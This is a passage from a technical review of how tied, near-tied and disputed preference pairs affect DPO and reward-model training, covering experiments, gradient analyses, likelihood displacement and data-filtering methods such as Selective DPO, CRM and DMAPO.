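A better test is to compare training on clear pairs alone with training on the same pairs plus near-ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for machine translation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a language model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations of each sentence formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the chosen response. They then ran DPO on the clear pairs alone and on the clear and tied pairs together, for a range of values of DPO's constant β.

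| Task | Before DPO | Best result with clear pairs | Best result with clear and tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 61.6 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
| French to English | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 |

(The table leaves out a run on clear pairs that reached 67.7 by producing translations three times too long, which BLEURT failed to penalize.)

Adding tied pairs slightly lowered the best score on both tasks. Even when ties made up half of the training set, the policy kept about nine tenths of its improvement on Chinese and more than that on French. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, so a difference of 0.1 means very little. They also found worse results on a third task, summarizing Reddit posts, where only about 15% of the pairs were ties.

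Tied pairs also kept the policy closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, which is how much the probabilities of the policy's outputs have changed. With β at 0.7, the divergence was 44 for the policy trained on clear Chinese pairs and 13 for the one trained on both clear and tied pairs. This smaller change does not fully explain why the second policy did worse, because a gap remains at roughly equal divergences. The policy trained on clear pairs scored 67.1 at a divergence of 29, while those trained on both sets scored 66.6 at divergences of 26 and 36.

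To check whether the tied pairs in the summarization experiment were really ties, Chen and colleagues reversed the label on every one and trained again. At the setting they tested, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time with reversed labels and 58.6% with the original ones. With only 256 summaries, this difference is well within chance. So it hardly mattered which response the labels favored, but including the pairs lowered performance. This is better evidence of harm than a 50% score after training on one group of pairs alone, because the clear pairs were in the training data both with and without the ties.

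However, the extra pairs also meant more training. In the translation experiments, the combined set was twice as large, so the policy took about twice as many steps, which could have affected the result regardless of what the pairs contained.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, kept the training set size fixed instead. They used DPO to train Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, meaning that both responses had the same quality score. They also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with and without 17% ties. The accuracy figures below are for held-out pairs with a clear winner, and MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

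| Measure, Mistral-7B | Without ties | With 17–20% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, UltraFeedback | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, Chatbot Arena | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| MT-Bench, trained on UltraFeedback | 5.94 | 5.55 |
| MT-Bench, trained on Chatbot Arena | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests, UltraFeedback | 66.2% | 70.8% |

Three measures got worse and two got better. The losses in accuracy amount to 21 and 17 pairs out of 1,500, about what chance alone could produce. The average on the knowledge and reasoning tests rose a lot with 20% ties but dropped back to 65.6% with 30%, below its level with no ties. There is no obvious reason for ties to help that much at 20% and hurt at 30%, so the training was probably unstable. Llama 3's averages on the same tests stay between 70.4% and 70.8% whatever the share of ties.

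Holding the size fixed also means that each tie takes the place of a clear pair, so a set of 20,000 pairs with 20% ties has only 16,000 clear pairs. If the model does worse, the cause could be the 4,000 ties or the absence of 4,000 clear pairs, and Guo and colleagues cannot separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues provide a little more evidence in an appendix. They built up HH-RLHF from the strongest pairs downwards and retrained a reward model from scratch at each size. Validation accuracy didn't decline during training as long as the data contained no wrong labels. By their classification, some of these datasets should have included the ambiguous fifth. When they started from the weakest pairs instead, the models needed a large amount of good data to overcome the wrong labels among those pairs. Both results suggest that mislabelled pairs do more damage than ambiguous ones. But the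 researchers report the results only as graphs, and the larger datasets also meant more training.

### Judges that favor clear-cut data

In most of these experiments, the grader resembles whatever was used to select the clear pairs. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and Pang and colleagues used its successor, GPT-4.1, as the judge. Chen and colleagues used BLEURT both to choose the clear translation pairs and to grade the final translations, and they graded summaries with a reward model. A policy trained on 5,000 pairs with wide gaps in GPT-4's ratings learns to produce the kind of response GPT-4 rates highly, so it will naturally score well when a similar model grades it.

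For split pairs, this could make a harmless effect look like damage. Training on many pairs like the necklace one, where people disagree about length, would not consistently push a policy towards long answers. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers, that policy will score below one trained on pairs where the longer answer always won, even if people would be equally happy with both.

A few results are less exposed to this problem. The policy trained on clear Chinese pairs also scored higher on COMET, a second translation metric that wasn't used to choose the pairs, with a best score of 81.3 against 80.6 among the runs with normal-length translations. Guo and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test used human votes, and adding ties lowered accuracy there by about as much as on UltraFeedback. So the small losses from adding ties probably don't just reflect an AI judge's preferences. The much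 larger gaps in Zhang, Jing and colleagues' comparison rely on GPT-4's judgments alone.

The answer also depends on the test. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy only on pairs with a clear winner, so a model got no credit for recognizing a tie. Chen and colleagues also tested held-out ties. The policy trained only on clear pairs usually gave one of two near-equal translations an almost 100% probability of being better. Adding tied pairs to the training data made the policy's translations worse, but it moved most of these predictions towards 50%, the correct value for a tie.

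### An experiment that would isolate harm

To separate harm from mere lack of information, researchers would need at least three training sets. With the numbers from Guo and colleagues' experiment, they could be:

| Set | Clear pairs | Ambiguous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small clean set | 16,000 | 0 |
| Mixed set | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Large clean set | 20,000 | 0 |

If the mixed set produces a worse model than the small clean set, the ambiguous pairs are harmful. If it matches the small clean set but falls short of the large clean set, they are uninformative, and their only drawback is that 4,000 clear pairs could have taken their place. Chen and colleagues compared only a small clean set with a mixed one, and Guo and colleagues compared only a mixed set with a large clean one.

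The small clean set should also get as many training steps as the mixed one, which means 1.25 passes through its pairs for every pass through the mixed set. Researchers would have to tune β separately for each set, since Chen and colleagues' results depend on it. They would also have to repeat every run with several random seeds, because differences of half a point are too small to trust otherwise.

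Finally, the experiment should treat near-ties and split pairs separately. All the studies that mixed or isolated ambiguous pairs identified them by model margins, training losses, automatic scores or a single visitor's vote. None used pairs on which several people had disagreed, so the limited evidence of harm concerns near-ties and provides almost no information about split pairs. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 could fill this gap because they include individual votes.

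## Why would an ambiguous pair do harm instead of merely adding nothing?

In theory, a pair with no clear winner should do no lasting damage, because its label is offset by opposite labels on similar pairs and the model ends up predicting about 50%. The arguments for harm all start from some way that real training differs from this theory.

### The case against harm

Suppose a fraction q of annotators prefers response A, and let m be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. If the label is the soft label q, the gradient of the loss with respect to m is

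gradient = σ(m) − q.

Training raises m when the model's predicted probability is below q and lowers it when it is above q. m settles where the predicted probability equals q, at m = log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 for a 2–2 vote and about 1.1 for a 3–1 vote. If an evenly split pair already has a margin of zero, training on it changes nothing.

Single hard labels can have the same result. A label for A has the gradient σ(m) − 1 and a label for B has the gradient σ(m). If the annotator is a random member of the population, the expected gradient is again σ(m) − q. If the model treats 1,000 near-ties alike and each is labelled by coin toss, then at a margin of zero each label contributes a gradient of size 0.5. These gradients mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 16 in one direction. For 1,000 clear pairs whose gradients all point the same way, the total would start at 500.

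Close pairs are even the most informative ones, as measured by Fisher information, which reflects how precisely we can estimate an unknown quantity, here the true margin, from a label. If p is the true probability that a judge picks A, one label carries Fisher information of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 0.20 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. When nearly everyone picks A, the votes look much the same whether the true margin is 4 or 6.

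A pair provides less of this information if the responses barely differ or the judge isn't paying attention. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) shows that in a linear reward model, p(1 − p) is multiplied by the squared difference between the two responses' features. The two replies about a running routine are so alike that even an evenly split vote on them teaches the model little, while the long and short answers about necklaces could teach it a lot. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the information is also multiplied by β², where β measures how closely the judge's choices follow the difference in reward. Halving a judge's attention therefore leaves a quarter of the information. These results explain why some ambiguous pairs are less useful, but not why they would do harm.

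Even a precise estimate of the margin can leave it unclear which response is better. If 51% of people prefer A, it takes about 10,000 labels before the estimated margin is two standard errors from zero. If 90% prefer A, nine or ten are enough. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a related upper bound on regret, which is the true reward lost by picking the response that the reward model ranks first instead of the best one. The bound is proportional to the reward model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people's preferences for the best response are clearer. For a squared error of 0.001, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 when α is 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. So reward modelling is easier where people have clear preferences, but deleting the unclear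 pairs wouldn't necessarily help, because it doesn't make the preferences any clearer.

### Hard labels and majority votes

Training on a single hard label keeps widening the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, however divided people are about which is better. In a mixed dataset, only opposite labels on similar pairs can stop the margin from growing.

Majority voting weakens that protection. Suppose 60% of people prefer A on each of many similar pairs. With one annotator per pair, A wins 60% of the labels and the margin settles at 0.41, which is correct. If five people vote on each pair and the dataset records only the majority's choice, A wins 68% of the labels and the margin settles at 0.77. With 101 voters, A wins about 98% and the margin is almost 4. Adding annotators makes the label more likely to match what most people prefer, but a model trained on these labels will overestimate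 how strongly people prefer it.

Ambiguous pairs also account for a growing share of each training step. As a clear pair's margin rises from 0 to 3, its weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05. A near-tie still at a margin of zero then has ten times that weight, and a mislabelled pair at −3 has twenty times. Late in training, the model is therefore learning mostly from pairs it hasn't fit, many of which have arbitrary or wrong labels.

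Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, try to calculate the error that hard labels introduce. They compare the empirical loss, which uses the single recorded label, with the expected loss, which uses the probability p that a judge picks the chosen response. If m is now the reward model's margin for the chosen response, the two losses differ by (1 − p)m. Lin and colleagues square this difference and average it over the dataset:

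mean squared error = [variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of m².

The bracketed part is small when p is high and similar across pairs. They conclude that developers should train on pairs with large and consistent margins.

The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that each pair has one label, and that the chosen response is always the one most people would choose, so p is at least 0.5. It also averages p and m separately, as if they were unrelated. But Lin and colleagues compute p from m, as σ(m), so the two rise together, and selecting pairs with large margins makes the last factor bigger. Keeping p and m together pair by pair gives a different picture:

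| Share who would pick the chosen response | Margin | Difference between the two losses | Difference between their gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

By Lin and colleagues' measure, an exact tie causes no error, and the worst pairs are those on which about 78% of people agree. The last column, which is 1 − p, supports their conclusion better, because training follows the gradient rather than the value of the loss, and a hard label distorts the gradient most when the pair is tied. But if the labels on ties are random, these distortions point in both directions and largely cancel over many similar pairs.

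Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the size of its margins, and retrained on the top 40% to 90%, with random subsets of the same sizes for comparison. They then tuned policies with the new reward models, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 512 test prompts with the dataset's chosen responses. They also ran a version with DPO, ranking pairs by implicit margins. These are the best win rates from each approach:

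| Model | Full dataset | Best random subset | Best wide-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (top 60%) |

Picking the best of several subset sizes inflates the scores of both kinds of subset, and training on a random subset beat training on all the data by 4.5 points on Mistral, so the results are quite noisy. But the wide-margin subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 11 points in all four rows. Removing obvious labelling errors can't explain this, because the ranking ignores the sign of the margin and would keep a pair with a strongly negative margin, like the one about studying for a test. Milder errors could still be common among the pairs with small margins.

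It is less clear what the filtering improved. On held-out pairs, the reward models trained on wide-margin subsets scored the chosen response higher about as often as the other models did, only with more confidence. Lin and colleagues take this confidence as evidence that low-margin data harms reward models, but a model trained on wide-margin pairs will naturally produce wider margins. Wider margins could still help the policy by giving it a stronger signal during reinforcement learning, even if the reward model ranks responses no better.

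### Memorized labels

Random labels cancel out only if the model treats similar pairs alike. A large network can instead fit each label separately, using details that distinguish the pairs, such as a turn of phrase. It would then learn large score gaps in opposite directions for two nearly identical pairs, even though the responses in each pair are about equally good. This could also distort its scores for other responses.

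*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that ordinary training forces a reward model to memorize noise. It splits the expected loss into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones, and notes that the second part dominates the gradient for examples whose labels are very likely to be wrong. This describes mislabelled examples well, but it assumes that each pair has a correct label. A tie has none, and if its label is random, neither preference direction dominates the gradient.

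*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows how much arbitrary labels can harm learning. The researchers trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2 for five epochs. It scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels, 75.7% with half of them replaced by random ones, and 53.2% with all of them random, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The 8.6-point loss probably overstates the harm from ambiguous pairs. Pairs with a clear winner also got random labels, many of which would have been wrong. The model also lost half of its good labels, which would have lowered its score even if the random labels had had no effect.

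Some reward models also appear to memorize very little. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked the margin of every training pair over several epochs on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets. Most margins stayed near zero and hardly changed, so those models weren't fitting most of their labels, arbitrary or not. A bigger network or more passes through the data could memorize more, so the extent of memorization depends on the training run.

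### When length decides

Labels on near-ties may not be random. If two responses are equally good, a judge may choose the longer one, the more polite one or the one with a numbered list, even when that feature doesn't make the response better. A model trained on these labels may then learn to favor such features, because the responses differ too little in quality for it to learn about quality instead.

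Suppose the longer response wins 60% of near-ties. A model that can't otherwise tell the responses apart will learn a margin of 0.41 in favour of the longer one. If it had no preference for length before, it now has one. But if it had already learned a margin of 1 from clear pairs, because good answers are often longer, the near-ties will pull that margin down towards 0.41. The same pairs can therefore increase or decrease a model's reliance on length, depending on what it learned from the rest of the data.

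Clear pairs can teach incidental features. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO generally puts weight on features that merely correlate with quality, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove that weight. The proof applies to small margins and a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features.

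They also prove that adding ties with random hard labels reduces this weight. If a model favours the longer of two equally good responses by a margin of 1, a label for the longer response pulls the margin up by 0.27, and a label for the shorter one pulls it down by 0.73. If each response is equally likely to win, the preference for length shrinks over many ties.

To test this, they trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped to determine which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby made no difference, but in the training data they almost always matched the better hotel. A blog post by the team, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, reports the following accuracies, where ties make up 30% of the data in the last two rows:

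| Training data | Irrelevant details still match quality | No relationship | Relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models in the last two rows trained on more data because the ties were added to the clear pairs. But the two sets of ties were the same size, and the set with larger irrelevant differences helped more in the reversed test, as the theory predicts.

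This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that ambiguous pairs are inherently harmful. It is also the most artificial, because the researchers knew exactly how good each hotel was and assigned the labels at random, whereas human annotators don't choose at random. The researchers warn that labels which consistently favour one side of a tie would introduce bias, and that incidental features are likely to sway a judge when the options are nearly equal. Asking annotators to look harder for tiny differences could therefore make the problem worse.

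In real preference data, the longer response does tend to be chosen. *A Long Way to Go* reports that this happens in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. These figures cover all pairs, so they don't show how strongly length influences near-ties.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a direct test. The researchers trained new reward models on the pairs where an earlier model had low confidence, roughly half of each dataset. They then measured the new models' accuracy and the correlation between a response's length and its score.

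| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, low-confidence pairs | Correlation with length, all pairs | Correlation with length, low-confidence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The correlation fell on all three datasets, when it should have risen if low-confidence pairs were the main source of the preference for length. The paper also found that the more confident a model was about a training pair, the more closely its prediction followed length, even when the prediction was wrong. Both results suggest that models learn to favour length mostly from a minority of easy pairs. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that relies on length will tend to have low confidence in pairs of similar length, and a model can't learn much about length from those pairs in either direction.

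Not every preference for length is a bias, since some people do prefer the detailed answer about necklaces. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of making reward models rely less on length also made them less accurate, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

In a later paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie with balanced labels changes nothing if the policy already scores both responses equally. The gradient, and so the correction, is largest when the policy strongly favours one of two equally good responses. In another version of the hotel task, they added the 500 ties with the largest implicit margins, where the policy favoured one response most strongly, and got 92.1% accuracy in the reversed test, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

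### When both responses become less likely

DPO has a problem of its own, which has little to do with whether the label is right. The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the chosen response from 20% to 10% and that of the rejected response from 10% to 1%. The chosen response goes from twice to ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss falls. But 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses that nobody compared.

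In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. They trained small and mid-sized language models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

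Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how emphatic. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −0.5). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction of their difference, (0, −1). Because the two words are equally negative, this push is only away from emphasis. Each word's score changes in proportion to how far its numbers point in that direction, which gives 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real models use thousands of numbers for each word, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same kind of calculation determines which words gain the most.

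For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A model represents the text up to each word as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. If H₊ is the sum of these lists for the chosen response and H₋ the sum for the rejected one, then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. In tests on UltraFeedback, groups of 512 pairs with higher CHES scores consistently produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. With low scores, the probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other didn't predict the effect, so pairs that look alike to a reader aren't necessarily the ones at risk.

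Likelihood displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts after training meant to make it refuse more. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B each write two responses per unsafe prompt, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. After training, the share of prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

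Picking the winner at random when both responses were of the same type gave similar results, so better labels wouldn't have solved the problem. Removing similar pairs solved it. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. The remaining pairs mostly set a refusal against a harmful answer, the comparison the training was meant to teach. The main comparison doesn't include an equally small random subset, so some of the benefit could come from training on fewer pairs. But training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, also lowered refusal rates, which points to similarity as the cause.

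Displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat training, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, because the probability can move to other good answers. Pang and colleagues suggest that displacement explains why DPO did worse on UltraFeedback pairs with small rating gaps. That is plausible for some of those pairs, but two very different responses can also deserve similar ratings.

### Hard labels or similar responses?

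The mechanisms need different conditions, so they affect different kinds of ambiguous pairs.

| Mechanism | Does it need a hard label? | Do the responses have to be alike? | Does it affect reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated margins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memorized labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learning incidental features | No, a soft label can favour length too | No, they must differ in that feature | Yes |
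| Likelihood displacement | No, but an even soft label gives no push at the start | Yes, in the model's representation | No, only DPO and similar methods |

The running routine pair is a candidate for likelihood displacement because its two replies are so similar. It can teach a model little about length or format, since the replies hardly differ in either. The necklace pair is much less likely to cause displacement, but a single hard label, or a narrow majority, could teach the model that everyone prefers a 356-word reply to a 53-word one, or the reverse. A soft label would correct that exaggeration. It would help less with near-identical responses that have a real but slight difference, because DPO would still push them apart, though only up to a limit.

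## How are ambiguous pairs filtered out, and what does filtering gain?

Most filters measure how badly a model fits each pair's label and drop the pairs with the worst fit. Models trained on the remaining pairs often score much higher on benchmarks. But a bad fit can mean that a pair is ambiguous, that its label is wrong, or that the comparison is too difficult for the model, so a higher score doesn't show that ambiguous pairs were the problem.

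### What a high loss can mean

Here are six invented pairs, with the margin that a reasonably good model might give each one.

| Pair | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, right label | +2 | 0.13 |
| Split pair, label matches the majority | +1 | 0.31 |
| Near-tied pair | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear winner, but the model can't see why | 0 | 0.69 |
| Split pair, label matches the minority | −1 | 1.31 |
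| Clear winner, wrong label | −2 | 2.13 |

A loss filter deletes pairs starting from the bottom of this table. If it deletes only a few, most of them have wrong labels or labels that reflect a minority opinion. If it deletes more, it also removes near-ties and difficult pairs with correct labels, because those two kinds have the same loss. A pair that annotators disagree on may be kept or deleted depending on which annotator labelled it.

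### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that difficult pairs do harm when they exceed a model's capacity. Their filter, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, and train a copy of the starting model on each half with DPO. Do this for three different splits, which gives six reference models.
2. Score every pair with the three reference models that didn't train on it, and average the three losses.
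3. Keep the share of pairs with the lowest average loss (50% for UltraFeedback) and run DPO on them, from easiest to hardest.

The second step uses held-out pairs because a model can memorize a wrong label it has trained on, which would make the loss misleadingly low. Since each reference model trains on half the data, training all six takes about as much compute as three ordinary DPO runs.

Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. The researchers recorded when in training models began to rank each of 300 test pairs reliably. The order was similar across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets, and its correlation with the average loss was about 0.93.

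These are the results on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard is a set of demanding prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Test | Mistral-7B, all pairs | Mistral-7B, easiest 50% | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, easiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
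| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

Part of the gain in raw win rate comes from longer answers, which Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge as a side effect of the method. They also took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper but tuned the learning rate for their own runs. In a more even comparison, they used the same training settings throughout and tracked win rates during training. Training on the easier pairs worked better for all four starting models and on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order in which the pairs were presented.

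The best share of pairs to keep rose with the size of the model. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, it was 64% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. Human disagreement about a pair doesn't depend on which model trains on it, so many of the pairs that hurt the smallest model are probably too difficult for it rather than ambiguous. Larger models might also be better at ignoring bad labels, which would produce the same pattern.

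The pairs support the first explanation. Around the 60th percentile of loss, where performance started to decline, the examples that the researchers read had correct labels. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012 and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino, and neither is a matter of taste. The hardest pairs look more like labeling mistakes. In one, the user asks for punctuation to be added to a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen response also describes the scenery at length.

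The filter also shows little sign of singling out near-ties. The researchers compared how far apart GPT-4 rated the two responses in easy, medium and difficult pairs, and the three distributions overlapped heavily.

Dropping difficult pairs can weaken a skill that those pairs teach. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO on all pairs and 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Some of the lost points were for correct answers in the wrong format, but Gao, Li and colleagues also attribute the drop to the removal of mathematical pairs. The score of a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, barely fell.

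### Two reward models that filter for each other

Selective DPO finishes scoring the pairs before the final model starts training. Having a model drop high-loss pairs as it trains would take less compute, but it risks confirmation bias.

Suppose 100 pairs differ only in length, and annotators chose the longer response in exactly half of them. A reward model that slightly favors longer responses will have a higher loss on the 50 pairs where the shorter response won than on the other 50. If filtering removes the 20 pairs with the highest loss, 50 labels for longer responses and 30 for shorter ones remain. Training on these pushes the model's predicted probability that the longer response wins towards 62.5%, which turns a slight bias into a clear preference that the original, evenly split labels don't support.

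CRM, the method from Zhang, Jing and colleagues, tries to prevent this with two reward models:

1. At the start of each epoch, rank all pairs by one model's margin, with the largest margins first.
2. In each batch, have both models compute the loss on every pair and pick the 80% with the lowest loss.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one picked.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever model does better on held-out data. Swapping selections keeps each model from repeatedly training on pairs that confirm its own bias, as long as the two models have different biases. It won't help if they share a bias, which is quite likely when both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs.

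The researchers tested CRM and several partial versions on HH-RLHF, using language models with 3 billion parameters. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, with the original labels and with 40% of them flipped at random. When labels were flipped, CRM kept 70% of each batch.

| Training method | Original labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.53% | 64.42% |
| Self-review (one model filters with its own losses) | 71.24% | 67.56% |
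| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.72% | 71.50% |
| Two models filter for each other, no ordering | 75.06% | 72.25% |
| CRM (mutual filtering and ordering) | 77.63% | 74.36% |

CRM beats the standard model by 11.1 points on the original labels. Ordering the pairs without removing any gains 7.2 of those points, and adding mutual filtering gains the other 3.9.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues attribute self-review's weak result to confirmation bias. Self-review did worse than ordering without a filter, but their description doesn't make clear whether the self-review model also used the ordering. If it didn't, it should be compared with the standard model, which it beat by 4.7 points, and with unordered mutual filtering, which beat it by 3.8 points. In that case, confirmation bias reduces the benefit of filtering but doesn't eliminate it.

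Sorting the data by margin also changes what the filter removes. Every batch then contains pairs of similar difficulty, so dropping 20% of each batch deletes some of the easiest pairs and keeps most of the hardest. The unordered version is a better test of filtering because it removes roughly the fifth of the dataset with the highest loss. In the ten-model experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, about a quarter of HH-RLHF had a negative average margin, so removing a fifth should mainly remove pairs that the models rank against the label and leave most near-ties in place.

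The RewardBench gain should be treated with some caution, because nearly all of it comes from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 82.3%. Accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 90.5%, and on difficult chat it fell from 48.5% to 48.0%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues warn that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solutions put their answers in a box and the incorrect ones put them under a heading, so a reward model can pick the right one by its layout. On RM-Bench, a newer and harder test, the two CRM models scored 63.1% and 65.8%, compared with 60.9% for the standard model. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, CRM gained 4.3 points with the original labels and only 1.1 with 40% of them flipped.

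The baseline score may also be wrong. The paper reports identical overall and category scores for a standard model trained on unaltered HH-RLHF and one trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, which looks like a copying mistake. But CRM also improved RewardBench accuracy with Qwen models of the same size, from 69.8% to 77.2%.

### Agreement between AI evaluators

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters much more aggressively, and it filters single responses instead of pairs. Its method, DMAPO, starts with about 13,600 prompts and has the model it is meant to improve write four responses to each. Three copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, then score every response from 1 to 10. One copy scores helpfulness, another factual accuracy and the third conciseness. A fourth copy looks for flaws and can subtract up to 0.15 points from each score.

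DMAPO labels a response good if all three of its scores are at least 7, and bad if all three are at most 4, provided the variance of the scores is below 2.5. It discards all other responses, which leaves 1,871 of 54,236, or 3.45%. It then trains the model with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

The first two columns of results are for Mistral-7B. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

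| Training set | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| 1,871 random responses | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| 1,871 responses that meet the score limits, without the variance test | 7.20 | 53.3% |
| 1,871 responses chosen by DMAPO | 7.50 | 57.3% |

DMAPO scored 0.4 points higher than the random set on MT-Bench, mostly because training on the random set made the model worse. DMAPO gained only 0.09 over the starting model. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 7.80, slightly below the starting model's 7.85, though the other training methods did worse. The paper reports no result for a random set on Llama. The curated data also took 13.8 GPU-hours to produce and train on, compared with 2 for DPO on 10,000 ready-made pairs.

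To test ordinary preference pairs, Yao and colleagues matched good and bad responses to the same prompt, which gave 742 pairs. Mistral trained on these with DPO scored 7.35, which is better than the 7.08 it reached with 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs but again below the starting model's score.

Most of the discarded 96.5% failed because they scored around 5 or 6, not because the evaluators disagreed. The median variance between the three scores was zero, so the evaluators gave identical scores on at least half of the responses. Two middling responses would make a near-tied pair, so DMAPO does avoid near-ties, but by keeping only responses with extreme scores.

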